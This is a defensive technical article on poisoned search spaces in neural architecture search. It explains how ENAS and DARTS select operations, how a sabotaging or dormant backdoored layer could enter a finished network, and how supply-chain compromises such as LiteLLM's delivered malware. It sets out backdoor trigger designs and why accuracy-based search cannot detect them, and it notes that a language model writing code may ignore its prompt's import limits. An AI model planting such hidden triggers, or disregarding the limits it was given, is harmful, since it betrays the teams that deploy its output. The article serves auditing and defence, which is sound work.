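# Poisoned search spaces in automated machine learning: malicious candidate layers and how to audit for them

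## How architecture search works and where its building blocks come from

Neural architecture search (NAS) automatically chooses a neural network's layers and connections by scoring many candidate designs. Engineers used to make these choices by hand, with much trial and error. NAS does most of that work, but someone still has to supply the search space, which is the set of candidate operations and permitted connections the search can use. A candidate operation is a building block the search can place in a network, such as a 3×3 convolution (a small grid of learned numbers that slides across an image and responds to local patterns).

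Some of those blocks are contributed operations, which are candidate operations written by someone outside the team that runs the search. The people who write them may be careless or, occasionally, hostile. A search space is poisoned when someone deliberately adds a harmful candidate to it. The candidate may be a sabotaging operation, which lowers the accuracy of networks containing it, or it may work normally until it receives a secret input. Either kind can end up in a finished network without any person deciding to use it. Wu, Saxena and Jain (2021), in *Poisoning the Search Space in Neural Architecture Search*, pointed out that NAS leaves people little influence over the design beyond the choice of search space, which makes that choice a security risk in its own right.

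### The three parts of a search

*Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) divides the subject into three parts. The search space defines which architectures are possible. The search strategy is the method for exploring that space, which is often exponentially large. The performance estimate is the method for judging a candidate. The simplest way to judge one is to train it fully and test it on fresh data, but this takes so much computing time that most methods use a faster estimate. In many modern methods the strategy and the estimate are hard to separate, as *Neural Architecture Search: Insights from 1000 Papers* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2023) notes of searches that train one large network for all the candidates.

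In the running example, a team wants an image classifier with 12 layers in a row. The search chooses one of six operations for each layer. Five are standard: a 3×3 convolution, a 5×5 convolution, a 3×3 depthwise-separable convolution (a variant that needs less computation), and two kinds of pooling, which reduce each small neighbourhood of the image to its maximum or its average. The sixth is a contributed operation, a block from a package that strangers maintain. The team added it because it looked promising.

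Six choices at each of 12 layers give 6¹² possible networks, about 2.2 billion. About 244 million of these (5¹²) do not contain the contributed operation, so roughly 89% contain it at least once. A network drawn at random would use it twice on average. Nobody can read through two billion networks, and real search spaces are far bigger.

### A search with a controller: ENAS

The example is a simplified version of an experiment in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the ENAS method. That experiment also used 12 layers with a choice of six operations for each, but the search chose the connections between layers too, giving about 1.6 × 10²⁹ possible networks.

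Earlier searches trained every candidate until it stopped improving, recorded its accuracy, and threw away its weights (the numbers a network learns). One such search, by Zoph and colleagues, used 450 graphics processors for three to four days. ENAS avoids this repeated training through weight sharing. All candidates are sub-networks of one large network, called a supernet, and share its weights. In the 12-layer example, the supernet has 12 × 6 = 72 blocks, which can be combined into all 2.2 billion networks. Two candidates with a 5×5 convolution at layer 4 use the same copy of it, so the weights learned while training one are also used by the other. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Neural Architecture Search* (2020), ENAS was the first NAS method to propose such sharing explicitly.

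The search then runs as a loop.

1. **Sample a network.** The controller, the part of the method that learns which operations to sample, is itself a small neural network. It works through the layers in order. At layer 1 it assigns a probability to each of the six operations and draws one; that choice feeds into the decision at layer 2, and so on to layer 12.
2. **Train the shared weights.** With the controller frozen, the sampled network classifies a batch of training images, and the usual training procedure adjusts its weights. Only the 12 blocks in use change. The next batch gets a newly sampled network. Pham and colleagues expected to need several samples per batch and found, to their mild surprise, that one was enough.
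3. **Reward the controller.** Now the weights stay frozen. The controller samples networks, and each one classifies a batch of validation images, a separate set that plays no part in training the weights. The accuracy is the reward. Choices that went into a network scoring above the running average become more probable, and choices that went into a poor one become less so.

Training adjusts the controller's settings θ to raise the expected reward E[R(m, ω)], where m is a network sampled from the controller and ω denotes the shared weights. The second and third steps alternate, for 310 passes in the image experiments. At the end, the search samples several networks from the controller, scores them on a single batch of validation images, and retrains the best one from random weights.

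Pham and colleagues reported that every search took less than 16 hours on one graphics processor, cutting processor time more than a thousandfold. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the 12-layer search produced a network with 4.23% test error, while a network they drew at random from the same space reached 5.86%. The controller therefore improves on random choice, but a random pick from a well-chosen set of blocks is already a decent classifier, so much of the quality evidently comes from the search space. According to *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019), the approach that saves this time also keeps any single architecture from its best performance, because no candidate gets weights tuned to it alone.

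### A search by gradient: DARTS

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, did away with the controller. Where ENAS draws one operation per layer, DARTS runs all of them at once and blends their outputs. Each operation o has an adjustable score α, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one:

share of o = exp(α of o) ÷ (sum of exp(α) over all the operations)

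If all six scores at a layer of the example start at zero, each operation supplies one sixth of the layer's output. If the contributed operation's score then increases to 1 while the others stay at zero, its share rises to about 35% and each of the others falls to about 13%.

Because the shares vary smoothly, the search can adjust them by gradient descent, the same procedure that trains ordinary weights. It alternates between changing the scores α to reduce the error on validation data and changing the weights inside the operations to reduce the error on training data. In principle, the weights should train to completion after every change in the scores, but that would be far too slow, so DARTS approximates it with a single training step. Liu and colleagues knew of no guarantee that the process converges, though in practice it did.

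When the search ends, the blend has to become an ordinary network. In the example, each layer keeps its strongest operation and loses the other five. The contributed operation at 35% would be the only one kept in its layer, even though the other operations supplied almost two thirds of the output during the search. As in ENAS, the weights from the search are discarded and the final network trains from scratch.

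The published DARTS method designs a small module called a cell and stacks copies of it, rather than choosing each layer of the full network separately as in the example. This matters to an auditor because an operation chosen for one place in the cell appears at many depths of the finished network. The search took a few processor-days, compared with 2,000 for an earlier controller-based search and 3,150 for an evolutionary one. Its best cell reached 2.76% error on CIFAR-10.

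Both methods are old for the field, but their techniques are still in use. *FX-DARTS* (2025), for example, keeps the softmax blend and the supernet but loosens the rules on how nodes connect.

### Backdoors, triggers and dormant components

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model. The model works normally on ordinary inputs but gives the output the attacker wants on inputs that carry a secret signal. The two measures of how well a backdoor works are clean accuracy, which is accuracy on ordinary inputs, and attack success rate, which is the share of inputs carrying the signal that produce the attacker's intended output. A well-made backdoor is hard to notice because it barely changes clean accuracy.

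The secret signal is called the trigger. For an image classifier, it might be a small, partly transparent patch, which is the example *On the Security Risks of AutoML* (Pang, Xi and colleagues, 2021) gives in its definition. A trigger can also be a condition that arises during the computation. Attackers design triggers to be inconspicuous.

A backdoor can be in the training data, the learned weights or the network's structure (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025, *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*). The structure is the computational graph, which represents the network as basic operations and the data flowing between them. An architectural backdoor is hidden behaviour built into this graph rather than learned in the weights.

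A dormant component is a layer that behaves normally on ordinary inputs and changes its behaviour when the trigger appears. Childress and colleagues compared such hidden logic to a malicious gate on a computer chip that does nothing until its signal arrives. They added that some variants shift the model's outputs slightly even without the trigger.

The distinction matters because ENAS and DARTS end by retraining the chosen network from scratch. Retraining erases anything the search stored in the weights, but the code of the selected operations carries over unchanged into the final network. The team in the example therefore needs to examine the code of the sixth operation.

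### How a candidate gets into the space

The simplest source of building blocks is a built-in list. ENAS had six operations. DARTS had eight for images: four kinds of separable convolution, two kinds of pooling, a pass-through, and a "zero" operation that stands for no connection. Pang and colleagues used a similar list of ten when they compared search methods. The blocks in lists like these are familiar, and a competent engineer can read all of their code.

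A team may also install a third-party package and add one of its layers to the list. It may copy a research project's published code, including its list, and edit it, in which case whoever wrote the original also wrote part of the team's search space. Or the search may use an operation registry, a lookup table that stores each operation under a short name. The search configuration then contains only names, so an auditor learns very little from reading it and has to trace each name to the code that runs, in the version the team has installed.

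*LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a study from Sony, describes a system that fills its search space automatically. A program reads source code written for PyTorch, a widely used framework for building neural networks, finds every class that defines a network module, and stores it in a database with its adjustable settings. The program took 167 modules from PyTorch itself, 107 from MMCV and 467 from MMPretrain, which are both computer-vision libraries, and 681 from timm, a collection of image models. Of these 1,422 candidates, 88% come from outside PyTorch itself. The method accepts any PyTorch-based repository, and its stated advantage is that new code needs no manual intervention.

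Yoshimura and colleagues ran the same search with a basic set of modules and again with the harvested ones. Accuracy on a 100-class image task rose from 33.21% to 40.78%. Each candidate trained for only one pass over the data, so the absolute figures mean little, but the gap is large and gives teams a reason to let in more outside code. Before a new architecture trains, the system checks that it runs, that it stays within limits on size and computation, and that the intended change took place. It doesn't check where a module came from or what else its code might do.

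### Searches in which language models write the layers

In 2021, Pang and colleagues named commercial services for automated machine learning from Microsoft, Google and IBM. Papers from 2025 and 2026 show an active research field that has moved well beyond photographs, though they don't show how many companies run searches in production. *LLM-Driven Composite Neural Architecture Search for Multi-Source RL State Encoding* (2025) applies NAS to agents that learn by reward and must combine several kinds of observation. Much of the new work relies on large language models. *Closed-Loop LLM Discovery of Non-Standard Channel Priors in Vision Models* (2026) describes systems in which the language model rewrites network code, instead of the random edits used in evolutionary search.

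In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026), a language model designs a complete network, marks up to 20 slots in it, and writes up to eight alternatives per slot as PyTorch modules. A conventional search then picks the best combination, much as in the 12-layer example. Across 17 tasks, including heart recordings, satellite images and protein structure, the system cost an average of about $58 per task and beat the published baselines on 11. Random search did about as well as evolutionary search inside these spaces, with each winning three of six test tasks. This again suggests that the blocks matter at least as much as the procedure that chooses among them.

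Every alternative must pass a validation check before the search begins, and the model gets up to ten attempts to repair one that fails. Defective alternatives can still pass, even when nobody intends harm. This happened on two tasks when Jeong and colleagues swapped in a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. On one of them, identifying the language of a written word, the starting network had an error of 2.44%, while the best network the search built from the slots had an error of 52.88%. The reporting rule excluded the starting network from the second figure, so a user could have kept that network instead.

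*EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to design networks instead of choosing from a fixed search space. One language model proposes a design, another writes the whole network as code, and the program checks that the code runs and fits the task before giving it a short trial. Later attempts build on the code of earlier ones, so a component can carry over through successive networks. The best networks reached 2.05% error on CIFAR-10. A run of 100 rounds took about a third of a processor-day and cost less than $4 in model fees, which a small laboratory or a student can afford.

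Code of this kind doesn't quite fit the idea of a contributed operation, because neither an outsider nor the team wrote it, and it can call packages that strangers did write. The search space then includes whatever the code imports. Jeong and colleagues tell their model to import only PyTorch when it writes a slot's alternatives. Yu and colleagues' prompt also allows standard Python libraries and two large libraries of ready-made components, torchvision and Transformers. A model may ignore instructions in a prompt, so they are weaker than a technical block. A search without a fixed space also has no list of candidates to audit beforehand. Only the permitted imports exist before the run starts, and the rest of the space is code generated during the run, one network at a time.

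## Who could plant a component, and what has been demonstrated

An audit begins with deciding what to guard against. In the 12-layer example, the team's sixth operation comes from a package that strangers maintain. A hostile author could use that package in three ways: its code could attack the machine that loads it, the layer could be a sabotaging operation, or the layer could be a dormant component. These payloads differ in how many conditions must be met for the attack to succeed.

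| Payload | When it takes effect | What has to happen | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that attacks the machine | On installation or import, or whenever Python starts | The team installs the package, or something that depends on it | Passwords, access keys and control of the machine |
| Sabotaging operation | During the search and in the finished network | The operation enters the search space and the search samples it | A competitor's wasted computing time and a worse model |
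| Dormant component | When a triggered input reaches the finished model | The search selects the component, the team deploys the network, and the attacker gets an input to it | A chosen output on a chosen input |

Code that attacks the machine does not depend on the search. It has already run by the time the controller samples its first network, and it may have sent the team's passwords elsewhere. Importing a package to inspect its layers can also trigger the malware, so an auditor has to read the files first or open the package on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or keys.

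A sabotaging operation suits an attacker who only wants a competitor to fail, since it works without access to the finished model. Its weakness is that it damages accuracy, which the search measures. Still, when Wu, Saxena and Jain added such operations to the ENAS search space, the resulting networks made more errors.

Malware only has to be installed. For a dormant component to work, the search must also choose it, the team must deploy the resulting network, and the attacker must get a triggered image in front of the classifier. If, for illustration, each of these three steps had an even chance and they were independent, the attack would work one time in eight. It is less likely to work than malware, but it gives the attacker influence over a product. The hidden behaviour is present wherever the team deploys the network, and it remains there after the team has cleaned the training machine.

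An intruder who runs code on the training machine can also change the search program, the training data or the finished weights directly. So a team that finds malware on that machine has to distrust the models it trained there, as well as replace its passwords.

### Who has the access

A package's maintainer can publish any of the three payloads. In a small project nobody else has to approve a release.

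An outside contributor has to get a change past the maintainers. Malware is poorly suited to this route because a layer has no reason to open a network connection or read personal files, and a reviewer may notice code that does. A sabotaging operation or a dormant component can consist of arithmetic, like any other layer. Childress and colleagues' threat model for a poisoned search space includes a third-party or coerced library contributor. A coerced contributor is a real developer acting under pressure, so a check of their identity and past work would find nothing odd. Identity checks help more against an impostor, who joins under a false identity and has to build up a record of useful work before anyone trusts their changes.

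An attacker can skip the review altogether by hijacking a dependency, which is a package that the team's chosen package relies on. The attacker usually doesn't know who the victims will be. Malware works from anywhere in this chain of packages, but planting a particular layer is harder. The most direct way is to control the library that supplies the layer, and there may be few such libraries. Almost half the candidates that Yoshimura and colleagues harvested came from one library, timm. Nothing suggests that anyone has tampered with timm, but an attacker who stole a publishing password for a library in that position could alter all the candidates it supplies.

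### Compromised packages from 2022 to 2026

An early case involved PyTorch's nightly version, a daily test build that relied on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch distributed from its own server. In December 2022 an attacker registered a package with the same name on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The standard installer gave PyPI precedence, so people who installed the nightly version on Linux between 25 and 30 December received the attacker's package. The attacker could do this without access to PyTorch's systems because nobody had claimed the name on PyPI.

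According to PyTorch, the package contained a program that collected system information, login keys for other machines and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, and sent them to an outside server. The program ran only when someone's code imported the package, which PyTorch did not do by default. Stable releases were not affected. PyTorch renamed the dependency and registered a placeholder on PyPI to prevent a repeat of the attack.

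The 2026 attacks targeted packages that people already trusted. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway through which programs call AI models from many companies. A search in which a language model writes the candidates could use a gateway like this to reach that model, although LiteLLM itself supplies no neural-network layers. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that they had obtained a publishing token through Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. The malware harvested passwords and files, and PyPI described it as running on installation. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) is more specific. It reports that the malware in both versions ran when a program imported one particular module, and that in the second version it also ran whenever Python started.

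Users downloaded the two versions more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM (2026) put the exposure at about 40 minutes, while PyPI's timeline shows 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is better supported because PyPI carried out the quarantine and published the intermediate steps. The same token theft led to malicious releases of another Python package, telnyx, and those releases stayed available for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

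In May, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages (LiteLLM, 2026). LiteLLM itself was not affected that time. One of the Python packages was mistralai, which programs use to call the French company Mistral AI's models. The malware ran when the package was imported, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* advised anyone who had installed and imported the malicious version to treat every password and key on the machine as stolen.

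LiteLLM's second compromise, on 21 October, is the most instructive for an auditor. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that the company had tightened its release process after March with signed software images, a private repository for releases and a rule that only an account tied to one office laptop could publish. Earlier in the week of the attack, the company had relaxed the laptop rule so that any two engineers could trigger and approve a release. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the company's own analysis of the attack. In May, someone at LiteLLM had accidentally put a master key in a public repository, and the team noticed but never revoked it. In October the attacker used the key to obtain an owner's access token and then the tokens of two engineers. The attacker used one stolen token to trigger the release and another to approve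 it.

LiteLLM said its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so the signature was genuine. IT-Administrator noted that the official source code for that version on GitHub was clean. The build had drawn on a lookalike repository whose name differed from the real one by a hyphen, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). An auditor who read the public source and checked the signature would have found nothing wrong, so the review has to cover the files that the team actually installed.

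Even looking at those files takes care, because the October malware ran whenever Python started, whether or not a program used LiteLLM. Python's package installer is a Python program, so the usual command for checking which version of LiteLLM is installed would have started the malware again. LiteLLM advised people to delete the malicious files by other means first.

All these packages carried ordinary malware, which the attackers used to steal passwords, keys and files. The published accounts mention no tampered neural-network layer. But the incidents show that attackers can replace a release of a package, and anyone who can do that can also change a layer inside it.

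They are much weaker evidence of how long a tampered layer would survive. In March, 13 users reported LiteLLM to PyPI, the first of them 79 minutes after the upload. PyPI recommends waiting a few days before installing any new release, which gives other people time to report problems. A three-day wait would have kept out both malicious LiteLLM releases. But waiting would do little against a dormant component, which sends no data and reads no files, so earlier users would have no obvious reason to report it.

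PyPI's other main recommendation, using lock files, does apply to contributed operations. A lock file records the exact version of every package and a checksum, a short code that changes if the package's contents change. PyPI estimated that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was latest. A team that fetches a contributed operation this way may audit one version and run the search with another. A plain list of version numbers is weaker than a lock file because it contains no checksums.

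### The evidence for a poisoned search space

Childress and colleagues divide architectural backdoors into 12 categories. Category C2, "Poisoned Search Space", covers building blocks that carry dormant triggers and that the search selects like any other candidate. This is the danger in the 12-layer example. The only evidence they cite for this category is a 2023 conference paper, *The Dark Side of AutoML*.

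That paper doesn't fit the category. Childress and colleagues credit it and an earlier preprint with introducing an attack called EVAS. The preprint, *Neural Architectural Backdoors* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2022), assumes that the attacker runs the search, using five standard operations, and publishes the resulting architecture. Nobody adds a harmful operation to another team's search space. The victim adopts a finished design and may never run a search.

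Childress and colleagues cite no experiment in which someone put a dormant component into a search space and ran the search. There is evidence for the separate steps. Wu, Saxena and Jain showed that added operations can harm a search, and several studies in the survey describe hidden layers that keep working after retraining. None of this work measures how often a search would choose such a layer.

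The search may well select a dormant malicious component, because it scores candidates by their accuracy on ordinary images. A component that behaves like a good convolution on those images would score as well as one, so the score could not reveal the difference. However, the hidden part might shift the outputs slightly or make the layer harder to train, and then the search would tend to choose one of the five standard operations instead.

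The component may need to be selected at only one position in the network, so a modest loss of performance would not reliably keep it out. A search with no preference among the six operations would include it in at least one of the twelve positions about 89% of the time. If the hidden part made the layer noticeably worse, so that its chance at each position fell from one in six to one in fifty, the probability that it appears somewhere would be 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. These figures assume that the choices are independent, which they aren't in a real search, and a working attack might need the component in a particular place.

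A newer experiment concerns the reuse of shared components, though not search. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) planted dormant logic in models that handle images and text. Their attacker tampers with a model before its release and has no access to the users' data, servers or prompts. The users test the model on standard benchmarks and routinely inspect its files. When a chosen piece of text appears in the input, the hidden logic shifts the model's internal values towards the attacker's goal. The attack worked on several families of models, in tasks from answering questions about pictures to generating images.

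Briglia and colleagues cite the LiteLLM incident as a sign that attackers can compromise trusted AI software and reach the people who reuse it. The comparison is fair as far as delivery goes, but LiteLLM's malware had nothing to do with a model's structure. Their attacker also works out the shift by measuring the internal values of a trained model. A contributor to a search space can't do this, because they write the candidate operation before the final network exists, and that network then trains from random weights. Their design would therefore not transfer directly to a search, although designs that don't need this measurement could.

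### Protect AI's count of suspicious models

The survey by Childress and colleagues may give readers the impression that architectural backdoors are already common, largely because it repeats figures from Protect AI. This company sells security tools for machine learning and scans the models on Hugging Face, a public model-sharing site. The figures cover about six months, in which the company's scanner examined 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and produced about 352,000 findings in 51,700 models.

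These are a vendor's own figures, and it is unclear how many of the findings concern architectural backdoors. The survey's introduction links the whole total to structures that resemble such backdoors. A later passage describes the same total as unsafe or suspicious findings, and adds only that new detectors had found "additional architectural backdoors", without giving a number. Elsewhere the survey mentions 57 suspect models in ONNX, a common file format for neural networks. The gap between 57 and 352,000 is too wide for an auditor to use the larger figure as an estimate of the danger.

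The survey is also inconsistent about how solid the findings are. In one passage, it calls Protect AI's reports the first confirmed examples of hidden branches that someone inserted while exporting a model to a file. In another, it says that no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger these branches, and treats them as suspicious rather than confirmed. The second description is safer, because a scanner detects only that a structure matches a pattern, and confirming a backdoor requires finding an input that triggers it.

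Odd structures can also have innocent causes. Childress and colleagues describe a separate scan of 1,680 ONNX models, in which 269, about one in six, leaked information between different users' inputs when processing them together. The leaks came from misuse of one standard operation, with no sign of an attacker. A scanner's flag is therefore little more than a reason to investigate.

Protect AI's reports concern finished models, too. They give no indication of how often a contributed operation in a search space is malicious.

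### How much effort the threat deserves

Ordinary malware comes first on the list because attackers have used it repeatedly, it works whether or not the search selects the component, and it can run before the audit has properly begun. Any team that installs outside packages has to deal with it, whatever the model is for.

The case for worrying about dormant components is weaker. Attackers can use stolen passwords within hours. The Vanguard USA reported that the thieves in the October attack were testing stolen cloud accounts about four and a half hours later. A dormant component may take months to benefit an attacker, if it ever does, so someone who has broken into a popular package will usually have a better use for it. But the malware cases came to light partly because malware does things that people notice. Few teams would have had any reason to look for a dormant component, so the lack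 of known cases is weak evidence that none exist.

How closely a team should check an operation depends on who can send inputs to the finished model and who would benefit from a wrong answer. If the team's classifier screens pictures that the public uploads to a website, an outsider can submit a triggered image at any time, and has an obvious motive if the trigger gets a banned picture through. That team should read the sixth operation line by line or leave it out. If the same classifier only sorts photographs from the team's own laboratory camera, an outsider would have great difficulty showing it a trigger, and a sabotaging operation is the more realistic worry.

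## How a search selects a component that nobody chose

In the 12-layer example, the search, rather than anyone on the team, chooses whether layer 7 uses the contributed operation. It scores each candidate network by its accuracy on the validation images, which are ordinary photographs, so whether the operation reaches the finished network depends on what it does with such photographs. The operation might garble them, pass them on almost unchanged, or process them well while also containing a dormant part.

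### What accuracy on ordinary images reveals

Suppose first that the contributed operation replaces its input with random numbers. Networks that contain it make more mistakes, so the search should remove it without help. In DARTS, the validation error lowers the operation's score. In ENAS, these networks receive less reward, so the controller gradually makes the operation less probable. This requires comparing many networks, because each reward is a single number for a whole 12-layer network and doesn't identify the operation that caused the mistakes.

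A neutral operation, such as one that passes on its input unchanged, gives the search a much weaker signal. The network loses one layer of processing and still has eleven. If accuracy barely changes, random variation in training can determine whether the search favours the operation or drops it.

The useful operation with a dormant part is the hardest case, and a little notation shows why. Let f be an ordinary 3×3 convolution, g the contributed operation and h its hidden behaviour:

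g(x) = f(x) when the trigger is absent

g(x) = h(x) when the trigger is present

If none of the team's images contains the trigger, a network that uses g gives exactly the same answers as one that uses f with the same weights. Its accuracy is the same, so the ENAS controller gets the same reward. DARTS uses gradients, which measure how the error would change if a score or weight changed slightly, and those are the same too. The search therefore has no information that would lead it to prefer f, and a longer search, a better controller or more images without the trigger would not provide any.

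If g also handles ordinary images better than the five standard operations do, the search will favour it because it does make the network more accurate.

The hidden part can affect the search's choice if it changes ordinary outputs or if its trigger sometimes occurs in ordinary photographs. Checking for a trigger also takes some computation, which could count against the operation in a search that scores speed or size as well as accuracy, though the penalty may be tiny. The section on layers with a hidden trigger explains how such a part can stay idle and still survive retraining.

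### From one layer to the whole network

The 89% chance that the contributed operation appears somewhere in the network, which is 1 − (5/6)¹², assumes that the search is equally likely to choose any of the six operations at each layer. If the search learns to avoid the contributed operation, and its chance at each layer drops to 1%, the chance that it appears somewhere falls to 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. That is still too high if the attacker needs only one dormant layer. To get the figure for the whole network below 1%, the chance at each layer would have to fall to about 1 in 1,200. Repeated searches also increase the risk. If a team runs three separate searches at 1% per layer, the chance that at least one of the three networks contains the operation is about 30%.

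Real searches do not choose operations uniformly or independently. A controller might use the contributed operation in nearly every layer of a few networks and never in the others, or scatter single copies across many networks. Depending on how the choices cluster, the chance that a network contains the operation at least once can be anywhere from 1% to 12% if the chance per layer is 1%, and from 17% to 100% if it is one in six. An auditor can use the 89% and 11% as rough guides but should not report them as measured risks.

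The probability is also different when a search designs a cell that is repeated throughout the network, as DARTS does. If the cell has eight places and six equally likely operations for each, the contributed operation has about a 77% chance of appearing in the cell, and therefore in every copy of it.

### How often searches misrank their candidates

These probabilities depend on how well a search distinguishes good candidates from bad ones. The original ENAS paper compared its result with only one random network. *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (Yu, Sciuto and colleagues, 2019) ran each method ten times and trained all the resulting networks identically. On CIFAR-10, the ENAS networks averaged 96.76% accuracy and the random ones 96.48%.

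A gap that small could mean that every network in the space was good. Yu and colleagues tested this on NASBench-101, a collection of 423,624 small networks whose accuracies other researchers had already measured. The best network from ten ENAS runs ranked 96,939th. It had a 7% chance of beating the best of ten networks drawn at random.

They traced the problem to weight sharing. When they gave the controller the recorded accuracies instead of scores from shared weights, its best network ranked 4,610th, and its chance of beating the random picks rose to 90%. So the controller could learn well enough, but the scores it learned from were poor.

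Researchers measure the quality of such scores with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings of the same networks. For n networks, it is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ (n(n − 1)/2)

A tau of 1 means that the rankings agree completely, and 0 means that they are uncorrelated. If there are no ties, the search puts a share of (1 + tau)/2 of the pairs in the right order. For the largest networks in NASBench-101, Yu and colleagues found an average tau of 0.195 between the shared-weight ranking and the true one, so the search ordered about 60% of pairs correctly. In a small space of 32 networks for processing text, tau was −0.004, so the search ordered about half the pairs correctly, as expected from chance.

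The ranking can also change from moment to moment. *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) describes a run in which tau swung between 0.1 and 0.7 during the last ten passes through the training images. Stopping that search a little earlier or later could have produced a different network.

Unreliable scores matter most when a candidate operation is sabotaging, because a low score is the search's main defence against it. If the scores are close to random, the operation's chance of being selected at each layer is closer to that of a uniform random pick.

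### The preference of DARTS for operations that do little

DARTS has a different weakness, which is that the ranking it produces during its search poorly predicts the final ranking. *SGAS* (2019) found a tau of 0.16 between the two rankings for one version of the method and −0.29 for the other. The negative value means the search put more pairs in the wrong order than in the right one, which points to a bias.

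Much of that bias favours skip connections, the neutral operation described above, which passes its input on unchanged. *Regularizing Differentiable Architecture Search with Smooth Activation* (2025) explains why. Early in the search, a convolution's weights are still untrained and its output is erratic. A skip connection has no weights to train, so its output is steady from the start, and the search raises its score. By the time the convolutions have learned something useful, the skip connection's score may be too far ahead for them to catch up. *DARTS-* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found that skip connections can become dominant even when they start at a disadvantage.

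*Adaptive Channel Allocation for Robust Differentiable Architecture Search* (2022) reports five DARTS runs with skip connections and five without. Test error rose with the share of skip connections in the resulting network.

In *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019) gave DARTS only two operations to choose from, a 3×3 separable convolution and a plainly harmful one called Noise. Unlike a skip connection, which preserves the image, Noise replaces its input with random numbers. On CIFAR-10, DARTS chose Noise for five of the eight places in its main cell.

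The Noise experiment was not designed with an attacker in mind, but it is the clearest published case of a search selecting an operation that does only harm. The damage was also easy to overlook. After retraining, the networks DARTS found had an average test error of 6.95% on CIFAR-10, while a version of DARTS with early stopping reached 4.17% in the same space. On a similar task with 100 classes, the networks from the Noise space made fewer errors than those DARTS found in three other spaces without Noise. An engineer who saw 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 might be disappointed but would have no particular reason to suspect sabotage.

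The progress of the search would not have given much warning either. Zela and colleagues saw the supernet's validation error fall steadily while the networks they extracted from it got worse. In a space of 81 possible networks, DARTS came close to the best one, then moved away from it after about 40 passes. The supernet blends all its operations, so its accuracy is a poor guide to how well the final network will perform once the search has discarded most of them.

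The way DARTS makes its final choice is partly at fault. *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS* (2021) kept the DARTS supernet but judged each operation by its effect on the supernet's accuracy instead of by its DARTS score. In the space that Zela and colleagues built, this method consistently picked the convolution where DARTS scored Noise higher.

### What work from 2025 and 2026 has changed

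Newer searches rank candidates much better. In *Subnet-Aware Dynamic Supernet Training for Neural Architecture Search*, Jeon, Oh and colleagues (2025) started from a method that trains one randomly sampled network at a time, much as ENAS does but without a controller. On NAS-Bench-201, a set of 15,625 small networks with known accuracies, this method already reached a tau of 0.751, which means it put about 88% of pairs in the right order. They then adjusted the training to suit networks of different sizes and structures, which raised tau to 0.814, or about 91% of pairs.

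The remaining errors mostly favored smaller networks. Large networks learn more slowly than small ones, so a supernet that trains them all the same way underrates the large ones. Jeon and colleagues found that, among the best 30% of networks, the larger network was underrated in 76% of misranked pairs. Adjusting the training for size reduced this to 63%, where 50% would mean no bias. An operation with few weights to learn can therefore do well in a search partly because it trains quickly, so its selection gives an auditor only weak evidence that it is any good.

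Applied studies from 2026 give encouraging but mixed evidence on whether a supernet ranks networks accurately. *Breaking Robustness Barriers in Cognitive Diagnosis* (2026) uses NAS to build models that assess what students know. Its supernet's ranking of 50 random networks agreed almost perfectly with their ranking after separate training. *Agentic neural architecture search for clinical prediction from electronic health records* (2026) made the same comparison with 150 networks and found the supernet's ranking informative, though its quality varied across medical tasks. *DeepFedNAS* (2026), on searches for networks that run on small devices, warns that shared weights can rank candidates poorly.

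High agreement across a random sample can also give too favourable an impression, because the sample usually includes some clearly bad networks, which are easy to rank. But the team's search often has to choose between nearly equal networks, such as one with a standard convolution at layer 7 and one with a contributed variant.

Some newer methods avoid training a supernet and instead score untrained networks with a formula. This is fast, but according to *LESS* (2026) the rankings vary between search spaces and datasets. A team would have to test such a score on its own search space before relying on it to reject a bad operation.

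When *MIDAS* (2026) ran plain DARTS for 100 passes, long enough to bring out its known instability, DARTS again filled its cell with skip connections, while the paper's own method remained stable. In *confopt*, Jha, Moradian and colleagues (2025) tested seven methods of the DARTS family on nine variants of the DARTS search space and found no consistent winner. Plain DARTS narrowly had the highest average accuracy on one deep variant, but came last by almost three percentage points on a wide variant with the same operations. A team therefore can't assume that a method which resisted bad operations in a published test will resist them in its own search space.

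Better rankings reduce the danger from sabotaging operations but not from a dormant component, because even a perfect ranking on ordinary images would give g the same rank as f. If the contributed operation is the best block on the list, a more accurate search is more likely to select it.

### Flooding the ENAS search space

In the most direct test of sabotaging operations, Wu, Saxena and Jain ran ENAS on CIFAR-10 for 300 passes with 12-layer networks and added bad operations to the list the controller chose from. An attacker can do this without access to the victim's data or knowledge of the task.

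They tried four sets of additions. The first was an identity operation, which returns its input unchanged. The second was a pair of transposed convolutions, intended to roughly undo the ordinary convolutions. The third was dropout, which deletes part of its input at random. Engineers use mild dropout to stop a network from memorising its training images, but this version deleted most of its input. The fourth combined the other three.

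Wu and colleagues expected the controller to learn to avoid a single bad operation, so they added many copies of each. If the original list has |S| operations and the attacker adds q copies of each of |P| bad ones, then before the controller has learned anything the probabilities are

chance of a given original operation = 1 ÷ (|S| + q|P|)

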